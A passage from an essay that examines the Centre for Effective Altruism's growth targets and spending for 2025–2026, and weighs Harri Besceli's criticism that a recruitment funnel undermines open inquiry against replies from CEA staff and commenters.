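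CEA aimed to grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, to leave time to prepare for faster growth from 2027. It describes its growth goals as 10–15% for every tier, but according to a footnote, the goal is 10% for the four tiers in the table and 15% only for people who have heard of EA. Meeting the goals would mean about 63,800 people exploring, 11,000 actively involved, 5,390 committing and 2,970 in high-impact jobs. CEA has not yet released tier figures for 2026. In November, Robinson told the news agency AFP that "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York. That attendance is encouraging, but it covers only one event.

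### What the growth cost

CEA spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, 7% more than the year before (Zach and Oscar, 2026). EA Funds and Trajan House, an office in Oxford, joined CEA during the year. Excluding these two projects, CEA's spending rose 0.4% to $20.5 million.

CEA spent 7% less on programmes for the Actively Involved tier, 3% more on those for the Committing tier and 24% more on those for the Exploring tier. The Exploring increase was 59% if marketing and communications are included, though CEA argues that much of the extra marketing work was meant to improve EA's image rather than attract people. Even without that spending, costs for the Exploring tier rose about as fast as the number of people in it, so CEA became more efficient with people who were already interested but not with newcomers.

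The 0.4% looks better than it is for two other reasons. CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66, partly through transfers from other organisations, and anyone who arrived during 2025 will cost more in 2026, when CEA pays them for a full year. CEA's accounts also don't show the harm to its groups team. McCurdy used much of the team's time to build the growth model and admits that "the Groups team suffered". In the 2023 survey, people working on catastrophic risks named university groups as an influence more often than anything else, so the lost time may hurt recruitment into that work.

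### Besceli's criticism

Harri Besceli, who had evaluated CEA's grants to organisers and later managed grants at the EA Infrastructure Fund, left in March 2026. Two months later, Besceli argued in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that EA is dying as a community and an intellectual project, regardless of its attendance figures, and partly because of the pursuit of growth.

Besceli's main objection is that a funnel conflicts with open inquiry. If organisers already know which careers they want people to choose, they have answered the question of how to do the most good before a newcomer asks it. Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that leads out of sight, so nobody can know where it will take them. Besceli thinks EA's organisers usually have a good idea where people will end up, largely because they designed the funnel to lead there. If the real purpose is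 to fill jobs in AI safety, Besceli thinks it would be more honest to recruit for them directly.

Besceli also argues that growth selects for agreement, much as student groups do in Theo Hawking's model. A person can care about evidence and impartiality but dislike EA's fondness for numbers and economics. Others may see that person as less committed and offer them fewer opportunities, and EA may gradually lose them. Besceli credits CEA with some countermeasures, such as a contest for criticism of EA, but regards them as patches.

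According to Besceli, experienced members are also drifting away. None of the long-standing members Besceli knows belongs to a local group, and only a few are active on the Forum. The funnel offers people little more once they have changed careers. Losing experienced members matters because newcomers learn much of what is good about EA, such as its habits of thought, from people who have practised them for years.

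The argument about incentives is stronger than the evidence that EA is dying. Besceli relies mostly on acquaintances and on a Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology. The poll was held in 2022, well before CEA adopted its growth strategy. James Herbert pointed to the 2024 EA Survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable and people who had joined in different years were about equally likely to expect to stay. People who had joined earlier were less satisfied, as Besceli suspected. But another commenter noted that CEA's new strategy came too late to affect that survey, so it can't show whether growth has done harm.

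The drift also has more ordinary explanations. Arden Koehler, a long-time member, thinks EA went through a quiet period after FTX and has since recovered. In Koehler's experience, older members still do the work, donate and argue about how to do good, but with friends and colleagues. Another commenter thought people with EA jobs don't want more EA events in the evening. Buck Shlegeris avoids the Forum because of its "dumb criticisms", not out of dislike for EA. If these accounts are typical, experienced members haven't left EA, but newcomers to a local group would still rarely meet them.

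Some commenters suggested building groups around established members. One, a Quaker, said that Quakers pay administrators but leave spiritual leadership to volunteers, and proposed that EA groups do the same, with members contributing to the cost. Organisers would then depend less on a distant funder's opinion of their members' careers. Another commenter had argued for member funding in London but never persuaded the organisers, who already had guaranteed salaries from foundations.

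### The case for growing anyway

McCurdy replied to Besceli that EA's questions matter, but "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". CEA uses metrics partly to check that people are acting. McCurdy accepted that every metric has risks and asked for evidence of where CEA was damaging the community. In an earlier defence of CEA's strategy, McCurdy argued that new members also bring perspectives and knowledge that EA lacks, which would counter the uniformity Besceli fears.

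The philosopher Richard Chappell agreed that growth is good only if EA works well, but pointed out that if it does, missing out on growth would be extremely bad. If an additional 270 people in high-impact jobs would each save even a few lives over a career, a year of unnecessary delay could mean hundreds fewer lives saved.

Tristan Katz, who knows EA's community building in Switzerland, compared organisers to science teachers, who can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, encourage students to question it and still suggest a career in climate science. Another commenter asked whether EA should be as confident in its answers as a teacher is about cells. Katz conceded that economics or conservation biology might be a better comparison. This is a large concession because economics students usually hear from economists who disagree with one another, while a new EA member may hear about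 AI only from people who have already decided to work on it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also lists safeguards for quality. It says that it:

- kept the same admissions bar for EA Global;
- monitored what attendees reported doing afterwards, to make sure that the additional ones were benefiting;
- didn't advertise its opportunities board much, even though more visitors would have helped it meet its targets, because the board wasn't ready;
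- put staff time into pilot universities, although they add few people to the totals.

These safeguards deal reasonably well with the fear that growth will let in careless or uncommitted people, but they don't address Besceli's main concern, because keeping an admissions bar unchanged preserves any bias it has towards people who share EA's conclusions.

Some of the doubt comes from people who met the growth targets. Sarah Cheng ran CEA's Online Team, which met all its growth goals in 2025 and kept Forum use steady while cutting its staff from about five full-time equivalents to about two. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), Cheng says that concentrating on putting EA into practice makes sense if the other half of EA, working out how to do the most good, is healthy, but isn't convinced that it is. Growth can conflict with that other half on the Forum, where arguments about drama attract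 the most users and produce the worst comments. Cheng also wants a feature that would show which posts the moderators had rejected, but expects it to reduce the number of people posting at first, so a team with a user target has a reason not to build it. The Forum stopped pursuing growth in 2026.

### Whether FTX damaged trust or the brand

In its strategy, CEA treats FTX largely as a reputation problem, arguing that EA neglected to tell its own story and "let critics define us". Besceli answers that FTX happened within EA as well as to it, because many of EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Sam Bankman-Fried. People who had trusted those leaders' judgement were at least partly right to trust it less afterwards. Publicity can correct a misunderstanding, but this loss of trust calls for better governance, more openness and more accountability.

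One former CEA employee thought EA should accept that there had been one bad actor and get back to work. The former employee had seen how badly the scandal shook CEA's staff and took this as a sign of how much they cared about trust. Another commenter replied to Besceli that people could have seen the danger without detecting the fraud, because Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk and the instability of cryptocurrency were both knowable. It would be reasonable to ask leaders who planned years of spending around that money how they would judge the next large donor.

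CEA's own findings partly support Besceli. According to Zach and Oscar, research in early 2025 found that people familiar with EA mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year before, so EA's public image did not urgently need repair. CEA also accepts that its brand work has achieved little outside the movement so far. It wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three.

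Public criticism has since become harsher, though for other reasons. eNCA reports that a White House memo accused EA of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher AI regulation. Governance reforms would not answer either charge, and CEA is right to want people who can answer them. But answering Sacks will not reassure a member who wonders whether EA's leaders would be as easily impressed by another Bankman-Fried.

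### More people in certain jobs or better judgement about jobs

Most people in this argument want EA to grow to some extent, and most want it to reason well, but they disagree about what counts as success. Starting in 2027, CEA plans to focus on increasing the number of people who make contributions on the scale of a career change. Besceli would first ask whether members and organisations are really applying EA's principles, which is much harder to measure.

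Suppose two students finish the same fellowship. One takes a job in AI policy because everyone at a retreat seemed to think it was the best choice. The other spends months comparing options and joins a provincial health ministry to work on lead poisoning. CEA would count the first student in the top tier of its funnel. It might leave out the second, even if the ministry job does more good, because its method misses less recognisable jobs, as CEA acknowledges.

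CEA's 2018 formula for impact multiplies the resources devoted to doing good by how much those resources achieve. Recruiting increases the first factor and better judgement increases the second, so 10% more people and a 10% improvement in the average value of their work are equally good. EA began with the claim that some ways of helping are 100 times as good as others. If anything like this is true of jobs, choosing better ones could easily matter more than a year of growth at 20%. But if CEA's list of jobs is already roughly right, there is less to gain from more debate, and Chappell's worry about missed growth becomes more pressing. Koehler adds that people who expect powerful AI soon have less time for debate.

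It is hard to decide whether the list should include jobs at Anthropic because, as with OpenAI in the 2020 survey, people disagree about whether they reduce the risk from AI. The same hire could count as a success or a failure. Richard Ngo, commenting on Besceli's post, thought the rest of EA might end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by career placements. Someone else replied that Anthropic accounts for a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends.

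CEA could look for evidence of good judgement without giving up its targets. Each year it could choose 100 people at random from the top tier, ask what other work they had considered and why they rejected it, and have people outside EA grade the answers. It could also publish its list of high-impact jobs and record when an argument from a member led it to add or remove one. After conversations at CEA, Cheng expects its strategy from 2027 to start covering how EA works out what does the most good. So far, CEA has set numerical goals only for the number of people.
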